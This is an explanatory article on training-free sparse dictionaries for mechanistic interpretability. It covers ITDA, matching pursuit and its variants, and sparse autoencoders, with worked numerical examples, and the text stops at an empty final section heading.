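# Dictionaries of stored activations decoded with matching pursuit: a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders

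## What is a sparse dictionary of activations?

A sparse dictionary of activations is a set of vectors from which a researcher can rebuild a neural network's internal states, or activations, using only a few of the vectors for each one. Researchers use these dictionaries in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. They hope each vector will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Most work in the field gets its dictionaries from sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn the vectors by gradient descent, often from hundreds of millions of examples. A smaller group of methods skips this training and uses existing vectors, in the simplest case activations recorded from the network itself. A greedy search called matching pursuit then finds the few vectors that add up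 to a new activation. The main example of this approach is *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which applied it to language models of up to 405 billion parameters.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. As the text passes through its layers, the model computes a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, for each token. An activation is the vector for one token at one chosen point in the network, such as the one GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, computes for the word "surprising" after its eighth layer. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 numbers. In an image network, an activation belongs to an image instead of a token.

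Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of layer ℓ on the stream h as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately and starts from h′, the stream with the attention output already added. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After layer ℓ, the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. An activation is therefore already a sum, but its terms are the outputs of whole blocks, which are no easier to interpret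 than the total.

### Why a few directions out of many

Trying to understand a network by asking what makes each neuron active mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the residual stream, individual coordinates are even less likely to be meaningful, because no operation there treats them separately. As Barez and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and preserve the computation, so a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to the axes.

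A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (meaningful properties of its input) than its vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks with artificial data, beginning with five features in two dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions overlap. Measuring along one of these directions then also picks up a little of the others.

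Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this interference and explain why a network can tolerate it when few features are present at once. In their smallest case, two features share a single dimension. One is stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number, so as long as the two rarely occur together, the sign shows which one is present. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The difference grows with many features. A single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features present, whereas a search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

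Whether large language models work this way is still an open question. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because rotating perfectly perpendicular features away from the neuron axes also produces them, as Shi and colleagues note. A single direction also cannot capture some representations, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Writing an activation as a sum of a few directions is therefore a working approximation, which should be judged by how well the sums rebuild activations and how easy the directions are to interpret.

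### The sparse coding problem

Call the activation x, a row of d numbers. The dictionary D is a table with n rows, and each row is an atom, a direction vector that usually has length one. The sparse code a is a list of n coefficients, one per atom, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying each atom by its coefficient and adding up gives aD, the reconstruction of x. The number of non-zero coefficients is the code's L0. Leask and colleagues state the task as

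minimise ‖x − aD‖ over a, subject to ‖a‖₀ ≤ L0

where ‖x − aD‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and ‖a‖₀ counts the non-zero coefficients. Dictionaries usually have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Without the cap there would then typically be endlessly many exact solutions, and most of them would use a great many atoms.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best one-atom code is 4 times the second atom, which misses x by a distance of 3. Adding a third atom, (0.6, 0.8), makes an exact one-atom code possible, since 5 times this atom is x. But the code also depends on the procedure used to find it. A poor procedure could still return 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, which is also exact but uses two atoms instead of one.

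We therefore have to choose the dictionary D, then find the code a with D fixed. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. The second is hard at realistic sizes. For one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, Leask and colleagues used a dictionary of 17,939 atoms and codes of up to 40 atoms. There are about 10¹²² ways to pick 40 atoms out of 17,939, which is too many to try, so every practical method finds an approximate answer.

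Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, by having one atom for each activation, and still offer no insight into the network. This matters a lot for dictionaries made of stored activations, because each atom is itself an activation, so enlarging the dictionary makes it somewhat more like a lookup table.

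Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience were already working on both jobs in the 1990s, and matching pursuit dates from a 1993 paper by Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang. The classical methods usually ran a new search for every input, which Barez and colleagues say does not scale to modern language models. This is the usual reason for training an encoder to do the second job, but ITDA runs matching pursuit on each input.

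### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation into a sparse code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are the weights to be learned. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, which the literature on autoencoders calls latents, and f(x) is the code. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero and allows no negative ones, a restriction that the general problem above does not contain. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

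‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how heavily. Some designs add a further term that puts idle atoms back to work.

The procedure needs only recorded activations, not labels, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasizes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's announcement of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Leask and colleagues use "feature" for the true but unknown property of the data and "latent" for what the autoencoder learns, because the two may not match.

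Three designs come up repeatedly as points of comparison.

- ReLU autoencoders, the original kind, replace negative values with zero and penalise the sum of the coefficients.
- TopK autoencoders keep the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance.
- P-annealing autoencoders penalise the sum of the coefficients raised to a power p below 1, and p falls as training proceeds.

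Sparse autoencoders differ in how they encourage sparsity because gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of non-zero coefficients, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. ReLU autoencoders penalise the sum of the coefficients instead. This provides a gradient, but it also shrinks coefficients that belong in the code, and it gives the codes (4, 0) and (2, 2) the same penalty of 4. Raising each coefficient to the power p = 1/2 before summing gives penalties of 2 and about 2.8, which favours the sparser code. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) proposed p-annealing, which lowers p below one for this reason. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to activations from GPT-2 and GPT-4.

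A trained encoder computes a code with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. This is fast, but the code may not be the best one the dictionary allows. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) list this gap between the codes from a shared encoder and those from a separate search for each input as one of several reasons an autoencoder may fail to recover a feature. They also caution that a more accurate code does not show that its atoms are the intended features, which applies equally to every search-based method.

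### Scoring a reconstruction

The distance between an activation and its reconstruction is an incomplete measure of the reconstruction's quality, because the missing part may or may not matter to the model. A more informative test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. In the GPT-4 experiments of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with L0 fixed at 128, TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than reconstructions from other designs with the same squared error. The researchers were less confident in these runs than in the corresponding GPT-2 runs, though the results were consistent.

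The cross-entropy loss score, or CE loss score, expresses the result as a fraction:

(H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. Horig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H0 is the loss when zeros replace them. If Horig is 3.0, H0 is 11.0 and H* is 3.4, the score is (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions did not increase the loss, and 0 means that they increased it as much as zeros did.

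Deleting the activations severely damages the model, so the denominator is large and a method that does fairly serious damage can still score close to 1. In the example, the loss rose by 0.4 in natural-log units, which means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about a third. Differences of a few hundredths between two methods can therefore matter. Karvonen and colleagues call this quantity the loss recovered score.

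It is one of the measures in SAEBench, a public suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. The suite covers reconstruction, detection of named concepts, separation of unrelated concepts, and automated interpretability, in which a language model describes an atom in words and then has to predict from the description where the atom is active.

The suite is now the standard benchmark, but its scores are imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each of six tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He calculated from the spread that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 in automated interpretability, or 0.035 in detecting a concept from a single atom, for the difference to be meaningful. He advises against using two of the tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, because their scores fell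 as an autoencoder trained longer when they removed 500 atoms at a time. Leask and colleagues had already left both out of their evaluation of ITDA because the tests rely on assumptions about the decoder's weights that do not hold for stored activations.

### What "training-free" means

A sparse autoencoder uses gradient descent to jointly learn the dictionary D and the encoder that produces the codes. A training-free method uses a ready-made D and computes the code a for each activation by search. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work by a Google DeepMind team, including Neel Nanda, that combined the two approaches by keeping an autoencoder's learned dictionary and replacing only the encoder with a search.

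"Training-free" means only that the dictionary is not learned by gradient descent. The method still has to collect activations to store, and data can still determine which ones become atoms. The language model under study has also been trained. Leask and colleagues do not use the label themselves. They refer throughout to "training" an ITDA, and their construction algorithm is headed "ITDA Training". By this they mean a pass over recorded activations, about 1.2 million tokens' worth in their main comparison, to select which ones to keep.

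## How does matching pursuit decode an activation?

Matching pursuit builds a sparse code one atom at a time. At each step it picks the atom that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced the method to signal processing as a way to write a signal as a sum of waveforms. According to *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004), statisticians already had the same idea, which they called projection pursuit regression.

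Matching pursuit is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never undoes an earlier choice. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) note in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that finding the best possible code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

A dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions shows how the search works and how it can go wrong. The atoms are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0.8, 0.6) and d3 = (0, 1), all of length one, and the activation is x = (2, 1). The simplest code for x is 2·d1 + 1·d3, which reconstructs it exactly.

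### Matching pursuit step by step

The pursuit residual, written r, is the part of the activation still unexplained during the search. It is unrelated to the residual stream. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Set r equal to x and all coefficients to zero.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every atom.
3. Pick the atom whose dot product has the largest absolute value, and call that dot product c.
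4. Add c to the atom's coefficient and subtract c times the atom from r.
5. Go back to step 2 until the search has made L0 picks.

In the example, the dot products of x with the three atoms are 2, 2.2 and 1. The search picks d2 with a coefficient of 2.2 and subtracts (1.76, 1.32), which leaves r = (0.24, −0.32). The new dot products are 0.24, 0 and −0.32, so the next pick is d3 with a coefficient of −0.32. This leaves r = (0.24, 0), with a squared error of 0.0576. With L0 = 2, the search stops here and returns the code 2.2·d2 − 0.32·d3.

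The dot product with d2 fell to exactly zero after the first pick, and this happens every time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, restate the proof for an autoencoder that they train with matching pursuit inside it. Because atoms have length one, subtracting c times the atom removes everything in r that points along it, so the new r is perpendicular to the atom just picked. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

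‖r_old‖² = ‖r_new‖² + c²

For the first pick in the example, this gives 5 = 0.16 + 4.84. Since c² cannot be negative, the residual never grows. Each pick removes a fraction of the squared length equal to the squared cosine between the atom and r. An atom at a cosine of 0.3 to r removes 9% of the squared length, so the search progresses slowly when no atom is well aligned with the residual.

Subtracting each chosen atom's contribution before picking the next matters a lot when atoms overlap. A simpler decoder could keep the two atoms with the largest dot products with x and use those dot products as coefficients. It would return 2.2·d2 + 2·d1 = (3.76, 1.32), with a squared error of 3.2, because d1 and d2 point in similar directions and the decoder counts their shared part twice. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also works in a single pass. Its separate weights and biases can correct some of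 the double counting, but Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders still implicitly favour dictionaries of nearly perpendicular atoms.

Matching pursuit can pick the same atom more than once, so L0 picks produce at most L0 different atoms. In ITDA, Leask and colleagues run the search for a fixed number of picks. The search can instead stop once the best remaining dot product falls below a threshold, which lets the number of atoms vary between activations.

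### Refitting the coefficients: orthogonal matching pursuit

Matching pursuit set the coefficient of d2 to 2.2 when d2 was the only atom in the code. After d3 was added, 2.2 was no longer the best value, but matching pursuit doesn't revise earlier coefficients. In this example, a third pick removes the remaining error. The residual (0.24, 0) lies exactly along d1, so the search adds 0.24·d1 and reaches zero error, using three atoms for a vector with two coordinates.

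Without d1 in the dictionary, the search would alternate between d2 and d3 and never finish the repair. Each pick would multiply the length of the residual by 0.6, the cosine between d2 and d3, so the lengths would run 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on without reaching zero. If the cosine were 0.95, each pick would shorten the residual by only 5%. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) used a similar two-atom example in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* to motivate their modification of the algorithm.

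Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms by the same rule. After each pick, however, it recomputes all the coefficients by least squares, so that the code is the best one possible with the atoms chosen so far. With d2 and d3 chosen, the coefficients a2 and a3 have to satisfy

a2 + 0.6·a3 = 2.2

0.6·a2 + a3 = 1

The 0.6 is the dot product of the two atoms, and the right-hand sides are their dot products with x. The solution is a2 = 2.5 and a3 = −0.5. Since 2.5·(0.8, 0.6) − 0.5·(0, 1) = (2, 1), OMP has zero error, whereas matching pursuit had an error of 0.0576 with the same two atoms.

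Any two atoms that do not lie on the same line are enough to represent the activation exactly here, because the space has only two dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, 40 atoms span at most 40 dimensions, so some error almost always remains.

After the refit, the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, not just the latest one. OMP therefore never picks the same atom twice, and Tropp notes that it reaches zero error after at most d picks in a d-dimensional space, provided the atoms span the space. The two algorithms always make the same first two picks, because refitting a single coefficient changes nothing. From the third pick onwards, they can choose different atoms and produce different codes.

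The refit adds computation to every step but can reduce the number of steps. Pati and colleagues compared the algorithms on two signals with a dictionary of 351 wavelets. On one signal, OMP took fewer steps but needed three to eight times as much computation as matching pursuit to reach the same error. The other signal was an exact sum of three atoms, and OMP finished it in three steps, while matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation.

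The ITDA paper by Leask and colleagues is not entirely clear about which algorithm the method uses. Its main text describes plain matching pursuit, where each step subtracts the projection onto the newest atom, but its pseudocode for building the dictionary calls OMP. The difference could affect both the codes and the dictionary, since the reconstruction error determines which activations become atoms.

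### Gradient pursuit

OMP's refit also takes extra memory, because efficient versions store a factorisation of the chosen atoms. *Gradient Pursuits* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) develops approximations that use less memory and applies them to an audio denoising problem where OMP was not feasible.

Their simplest version, gradient pursuit, replaces the full refit with a single step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. This direction needs no extra calculation. For each chosen atom, the required change is proportional to the atom's dot product with the residual, which the search has already computed to make its pick. The only new quantity is the step size. If g is the list of those dot products and v is the sum of the chosen atoms weighted by g, the best step size is

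(r · v) / ‖v‖²

In the example, gradient pursuit gives the same result as matching pursuit for the first two picks. When d3 joins the code, the residual is still perpendicular to d2, so the step leaves the coefficient of d2 at 2.2. The results differ at the third pick, where the residual is (0.24, 0). Its dot products with d1 and d2 are 0.24 and 0.192, so gradient pursuit increases both coefficients together, with a step size of about 0.56. This leaves a squared error of about 0.0045, slightly worse than matching pursuit, because the residual happens to lie exactly along d1. On larger problems, being able to adjust earlier coefficients is usually an advantage.

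Blumensath and Davies also tried the conjugate gradient direction, which accounts for previous steps. Computing it exactly gives the same result as OMP and takes a similar amount of computation. An approximate version takes about as much computation as matching pursuit, and they found that it performed better than the plain gradient.

### Negative coefficients and non-negative pursuit

Both greedy searches give d3 a negative coefficient in their codes for x, while the plain code 2·d1 + 1·d3 gives it a positive one. This happens because the searches choose d2 first. At a coefficient of 2.2, d2 contributes 1.32 to the second coordinate, where x has only 1, and the search then uses d3 to subtract the excess. If d3 stood for "the text is in French", a coefficient of −0.5 would not be evidence that the text is the opposite of French, because the coefficient is a correction to another atom.

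The same ambiguity arises in ITDA. Leask and colleagues report that small negative coefficients are hard to interpret and that large negative ones make up about seven in a million of the total (0.000743%). One atom in their Llama 3.1 70B dictionary is the activation for the word "How" at the start of a headline. It has a coefficient of 4.331 on questions that begin "Q: How" and −3.615 on a sentence about a detox phase that has no obvious connection to the word. Small negative coefficients may be much more common. The published table for one decomposition with 40 picks lists 23 atoms and leaves out coefficients below 0.0001, which would exclude every negative one.

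Non-negative pursuit avoids the problem by not allowing negative coefficients, as sparse autoencoders do. It picks the atom with the largest signed dot product instead of the largest absolute one, and stops when no atom has a positive dot product with the residual. Costa and colleagues use the signed rule for picking atoms in their algorithm. In the example, the first pick is again d2, with a dot product of 2.2. The next dot products are 0.24, 0 and −0.32, so the search picks d1, leaving r = (0, −0.32) and a squared error of 0.1024. The search then stops because no atom has a positive dot product with this residual.

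A refit helps here too. Least squares restricted to d1 and d2 gives coefficients of 2/3 and 5/3, which are both positive and reconstruct the activation exactly. When least squares gives a negative coefficient, a non-negative version of OMP has to solve a constrained problem instead.

| Method | d1 | d2 | d3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two picks | 0 | 2.2 | −0.32 | 0.0576 |
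| Matching pursuit, three picks | 0.24 | 2.2 | −0.32 | 0 |
| OMP, two picks | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient pursuit, two picks | 0 | 2.2 | −0.32 | 0.0576 |
| Non-negative matching pursuit | 0.24 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.1024 |
| Non-negative OMP, two picks | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

### One activation, many codes

Because d2 equals 0.8·d1 + 0.6·d3, adding any amount t of d2 and subtracting 0.8t of d1 and 0.6t of d3 leaves the sum unchanged. Every exact code in the table can be made from the plain code this way, and t = 2.5 gives the OMP code. Three of the exact codes use two atoms each, so the number of atoms doesn't distinguish them, and requiring positive coefficients rules out only one of them.

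Another common criterion is the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which ReLU autoencoders approximate with their penalty. The plain code is worse by this criterion too, because its sum is 3, while the code with 2/3 of d1 and 5/3 of d2 has a sum of about 2.33. The plain code is the "true" code only if we know that whatever produced x combined d1 and d3, and we can't determine that from the activation alone.

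Tropp credits earlier mathematicians with an exact condition for when codes are unique. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Every sum of m atoms has only one m-atom code if and only if m is less than half the spark. In the example, any two atoms are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and only one-atom codes are unique.

Codes that fit real activations almost equally well also matter. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so swapping one for the other at a coefficient of 1 moves the reconstruction by 0.14. If the remaining error is several times larger than that, reconstruction error is a weak basis for choosing between the atoms, although they may come from different texts and carry different labels.

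### When greedy search finds the true code

Suppose that an activation really is a sum of m atoms from the dictionary. Tropp proved that OMP recovers those atoms and their coefficients whenever

m < (1/μ + 1) / 2

where μ is the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Under the same condition the m-atom code is also unique, and basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, finds it too.

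Let b be the size of the largest coefficient in the true code. The atom with that coefficient has a dot product with x of size at least b − (m − 1)μb, since each of the other m − 1 atoms can cancel at most μb. An atom outside the true code has a dot product of size at most mμb. The search picks a correct atom if the first quantity is larger, so that 1 − (m − 1)μ > mμ, which rearranges to the bound above. The residual is then still a combination of the same m atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step.

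Tropp notes that the proof extends to plain matching pursuit, which also picks only correct atoms under this condition. But it may have to pick the same atom more than once, so its coefficients can approach the true values without reaching them in m steps.

The example has a coherence of 0.8, the cosine between d1 and d2. The bound is (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125, which guarantees recovery only for codes that use one atom. The plain code uses two, and the search went wrong at the first step by choosing d2, whose dot product with x was 2.2, over d1, whose dot product was 2.

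The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a greedy search can succeed without it. With the same dictionary and an activation of (2, 0.1), the dot products would be 2, 1.66 and 0.1, and the search would pick d1, then d3, and recover the plain code exactly. When the coefficient on d1 is 2, the search goes wrong only if the coefficient on d3 is larger than about 0.67. Success therefore depends on the coefficients as well as the dictionary, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

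### Why the guarantee does not cover stored activations

Codes of 40 atoms, the size Leask and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B, would need a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013, which means every pair of atoms would have to be within about 0.7 degrees of perpendicular.

For smaller models this is impossible for any large dictionary, however it is made. Tropp gives a lower limit on the coherence of n atoms in d dimensions:

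μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The largest autoencoders that Leask and colleagues mention for GPT-2 small have 98,304 atoms. For a dictionary of that size in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.036, so no such dictionary can have a guarantee for combinations of more than 14 atoms.

Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the lower limit on coherence for 17,939 atoms is about 0.008. That limit doesn't rule out a guarantee for 40 atoms, but a dictionary would have to be designed very carefully to get close to it. I estimate that 17,939 random directions in that space would have a coherence of about 0.06, which guarantees recovery of around eight atoms.

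Stored activations are likely to be much more correlated than random directions. Activations from one layer tend to share a common component, which raises the cosines between them, and neighbouring words in a passage often have similar activations. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B contains clear examples of such neighbours. When Leask and colleagues decompose the activation of a word in a patent for a camera system, four of the listed atoms come from overlapping stretches of one other patent, about a composite member in an insulator. ITDA removes repeated activations from its dictionary but not near-duplicates, and one pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to a single atom.

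Coherence is a crude measure because it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Tropp also proves a recovery guarantee based on cumulative coherence, μ₁(m), which is the largest total of absolute cosines between one atom and any m others. Recovery is guaranteed when μ₁(m − 1) + μ₁(m) is below 1. In one of his examples, a dictionary with a coherence of 0.2, the simple condition guarantees recovery for only two atoms, while the cumulative one guarantees it for any number. The cumulative condition does not help much here, because at m = 40 the two totals contain 79 absolute cosines between an atom and its closest neighbours, and these must still average less than 1/79.

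Costa and colleagues cite a result more favourable to matching pursuit, which is that the search can still recover the right components from a highly coherent dictionary if the strong correlations stay within small groups of atoms. Clusters of atoms from similar texts might meet this condition, but a component shared by every atom would violate it.

The theorem also assumes that the activation is exactly a sum of m atoms, but Tropp shows that almost no vectors have this form when m is less than d. For vectors in general, he proves the weaker result that if the coherence is at most 1/(3m), the error of OMP's code is at most √(1 + 6m) times the smallest error possible with m atoms. For m = 40, this requires a coherence of at most 1/120 and still allows an error about 15.5 times the minimum. Tropp recommends treating this bound as qualitative.

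One response is to treat the atoms that a greedy search picks as proposals, then test them. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a different purpose, changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to a few of its activations. Each atom in its dictionary is the estimated effect of one possible intervention on the output, rather than an activation. These estimates assume that effects are linear and add up, which is only approximately true of a transformer. Zhang uses a version of OMP called Driver-OMP to propose a small set of interventions, refits their strengths, and then runs the real model to check the result.

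The check matters because the proposals were not the best available. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, Driver-OMP missed the target by an average of 0.20 of the requested change, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen interventions and 0.15 for a greedy search that used additional runs of the real model. On multiple-choice humanities questions, Driver-OMP missed by 0.28 and the greedy search by 0.07, although that comparison used only three random seeds.

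## How is a dictionary built from stored activations?

ITDA builds its dictionary in a single pass over recorded activations. It reconstructs each activation from the atoms already in the dictionary and, if the reconstruction is poor, adds the activation as a new atom. Atoms never change once added. The method is greedy both in choosing atoms and in decoding with them.

### The construction step by step

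Leask and colleagues choose the sparsity L0 and an error threshold τ in advance, then build the dictionary in six steps.

1. Start with a small dictionary that contains the most frequent activations in the data.
2. Decode the next activation x with the current dictionary, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
4. If the error exceeds τ, scale x to length one and add it to the dictionary.
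5. After each batch of activations, remove any atom that appears twice.
6. When the data run out, crop the dictionary if it needs to have a particular size.

The same vector of several thousand numbers can occur many times because this kind of language model computes a token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening words therefore produce the same activations until the words diverge. This is why the "How" atom in the Llama 3.1 70B dictionary has exactly the same coefficient on three different questions that begin "Q: How". The most frequent activations are probably those from common openings. The pseudocode also allows a random sample as the starting dictionary.

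An activation scaled to length one can still be reconstructed exactly. If the same activation comes up again, its atom has a larger dot product with it than any atom pointing in a different direction. Matching pursuit picks that atom first, uses the activation's original length as the coefficient, and reaches zero error in one step.

Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. Atom 16990 of the Llama dictionary, for example, is the activation for the word "surprising" in what looks like a blog comment. Decoding doesn't use the labels, and a label doesn't always describe the texts on which its atom is most active. But the labels make it possible to trace every atom to its source, and to run the same prompt through another model to compare the two.

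### A worked example

This example uses L0 = 1 and τ = 0.2, and the dictionary starts with the single atom (1, 0). Since L0 = 1 allows only one pick, the squared error is the activation's squared length minus the square of its largest dot product with an atom. In order A, the activations arrive as follows.

| Activation | Best atom | Squared error | New atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | none |
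| (1.6, 1.2) | (1, 0) | 1.44 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | (0, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.16 | none |

The last activation does not become an atom because (0.8, 0.6) already reconstructs it to within the threshold. Order B has the same four activations in a different sequence.

| Activation | Best atom | Squared error | New atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | none |
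| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.894, 0.447) |
| (1.6, 1.2) | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.128 | none |

Both dictionaries have three atoms and reconstruct all four activations to within the threshold, but they share only two atoms. The activations (1.6, 1.2) and (2, 1) point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.984), so whichever comes first becomes an atom and represents the other too. If they came from texts on different subjects, the order of the data would determine which subject appeared in the dictionary's labels.

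### The threshold sets the size

In ITDA, the threshold τ sets the acceptable reconstruction error, and the size of the dictionary depends on the data. With a sparse autoencoder, one chooses the number of atoms before training and measures the error afterwards. A lower τ generally gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors. For the four activations above, the dictionary sizes are as follows.

| τ | Atoms in order A | Atoms in order B |
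|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2 |

The order of the data affects the dictionary's size as well as its contents, and neither order always gives the smaller dictionary. In practice, one has to find a suitable τ by trial. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* when they applied ITDA to FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters.

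A threshold is also hard to reuse in another implementation. Leask and colleagues call their error a mean-squared error, but their formula sums the squared differences over all coordinates without dividing by the number of coordinates. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sum is 8,192 times the mean.

Cropping lets us compare an ITDA with an autoencoder of the same size, but a cropped dictionary no longer meets the threshold. In order A, dropping (0, 1) leaves one activation above τ, with an error of 0.64. Dropping (0.8, 0.6) leaves two, with errors of 1.44 and 1, so it matters which atoms are dropped. Leask and colleagues did not crop the ITDAs they built from limited data for Pythia-70m, a small open language model, because the dictionaries did not reach the minimum size for cropping.

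ITDA checks each activation only once, against the dictionary at that moment, so even without cropping, an activation's error can later rise above the threshold. With L0 = 1, new atoms cannot raise the error, because matching pursuit always picks the best single atom. With more picks they can, because the search is greedy. For example, matching pursuit with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs (2, 1) exactly in two picks, but adding (0.8, 0.6) raises the error to 0.0576, because the search picks the new atom first.

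### Data order and batches

Leask and colleagues write that the order of the data "could be very important" for models that generate text one token at a time, and they hope others will refine the construction. Their tables for Llama 3.1 70B give some idea of how much the order might matter.

The four atoms from the patent about an insulator are numbered 7864, 7878, 7889 and 7903, so the gaps between their numbers are 14, 11 and 14. Each atom is shown with a snippet of about 20 tokens from its prompt, and the starts of the four snippets are roughly the same distances apart in tokens. If the numbers follow the order in which ITDA added the atoms, every token in this stretch of the patent became an atom. Atoms 3993 and 4006, from a passage on heart disease, show the same pattern. But atoms 14123 and 14124 come from points about 11 tokens apart in another patent, so by that stage ITDA was skipping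 most tokens.

A few snippets are not enough to establish the rate for the whole run. But if ITDA added nearly every token up to about atom 8,000, then almost half of the 17,939 atoms came from roughly the first 1% of a million activations, and different opening documents would have made that half very different. This would also explain why so many atoms in the published decompositions come from neighbouring words in the same document.

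Shabalin and colleagues tried to restrict this early growth by limiting how many activations they added at a time, but this did not significantly improve the trade-off between dictionary size and reconstruction accuracy. They ran the experiment on images, where neighbouring activations are also similar, and did not report trying different data orders.

For speed, ITDA decodes activations in batches, using the same dictionary for the whole batch, so an activation cannot use an atom that comes from another member of its batch. If the four activations in the example arrive as one batch, their errors with the atom (1, 0) are 0, 1.44, 1 and 1. The last three become atoms, giving a dictionary of four that includes the near-identical pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.894, 0.447). The order within the batch no longer matters, but the dictionary has one more atom than it needs, and the filter for exact repeats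 does not remove it.

Larger batches should therefore produce more near-duplicates, especially if a batch contains consecutive tokens from the same document. Shuffling the activations beforehand would reduce the problem by spreading each document over many batches, but it requires storing the activations first instead of processing them as the model produces them.

### Long activations and outliers

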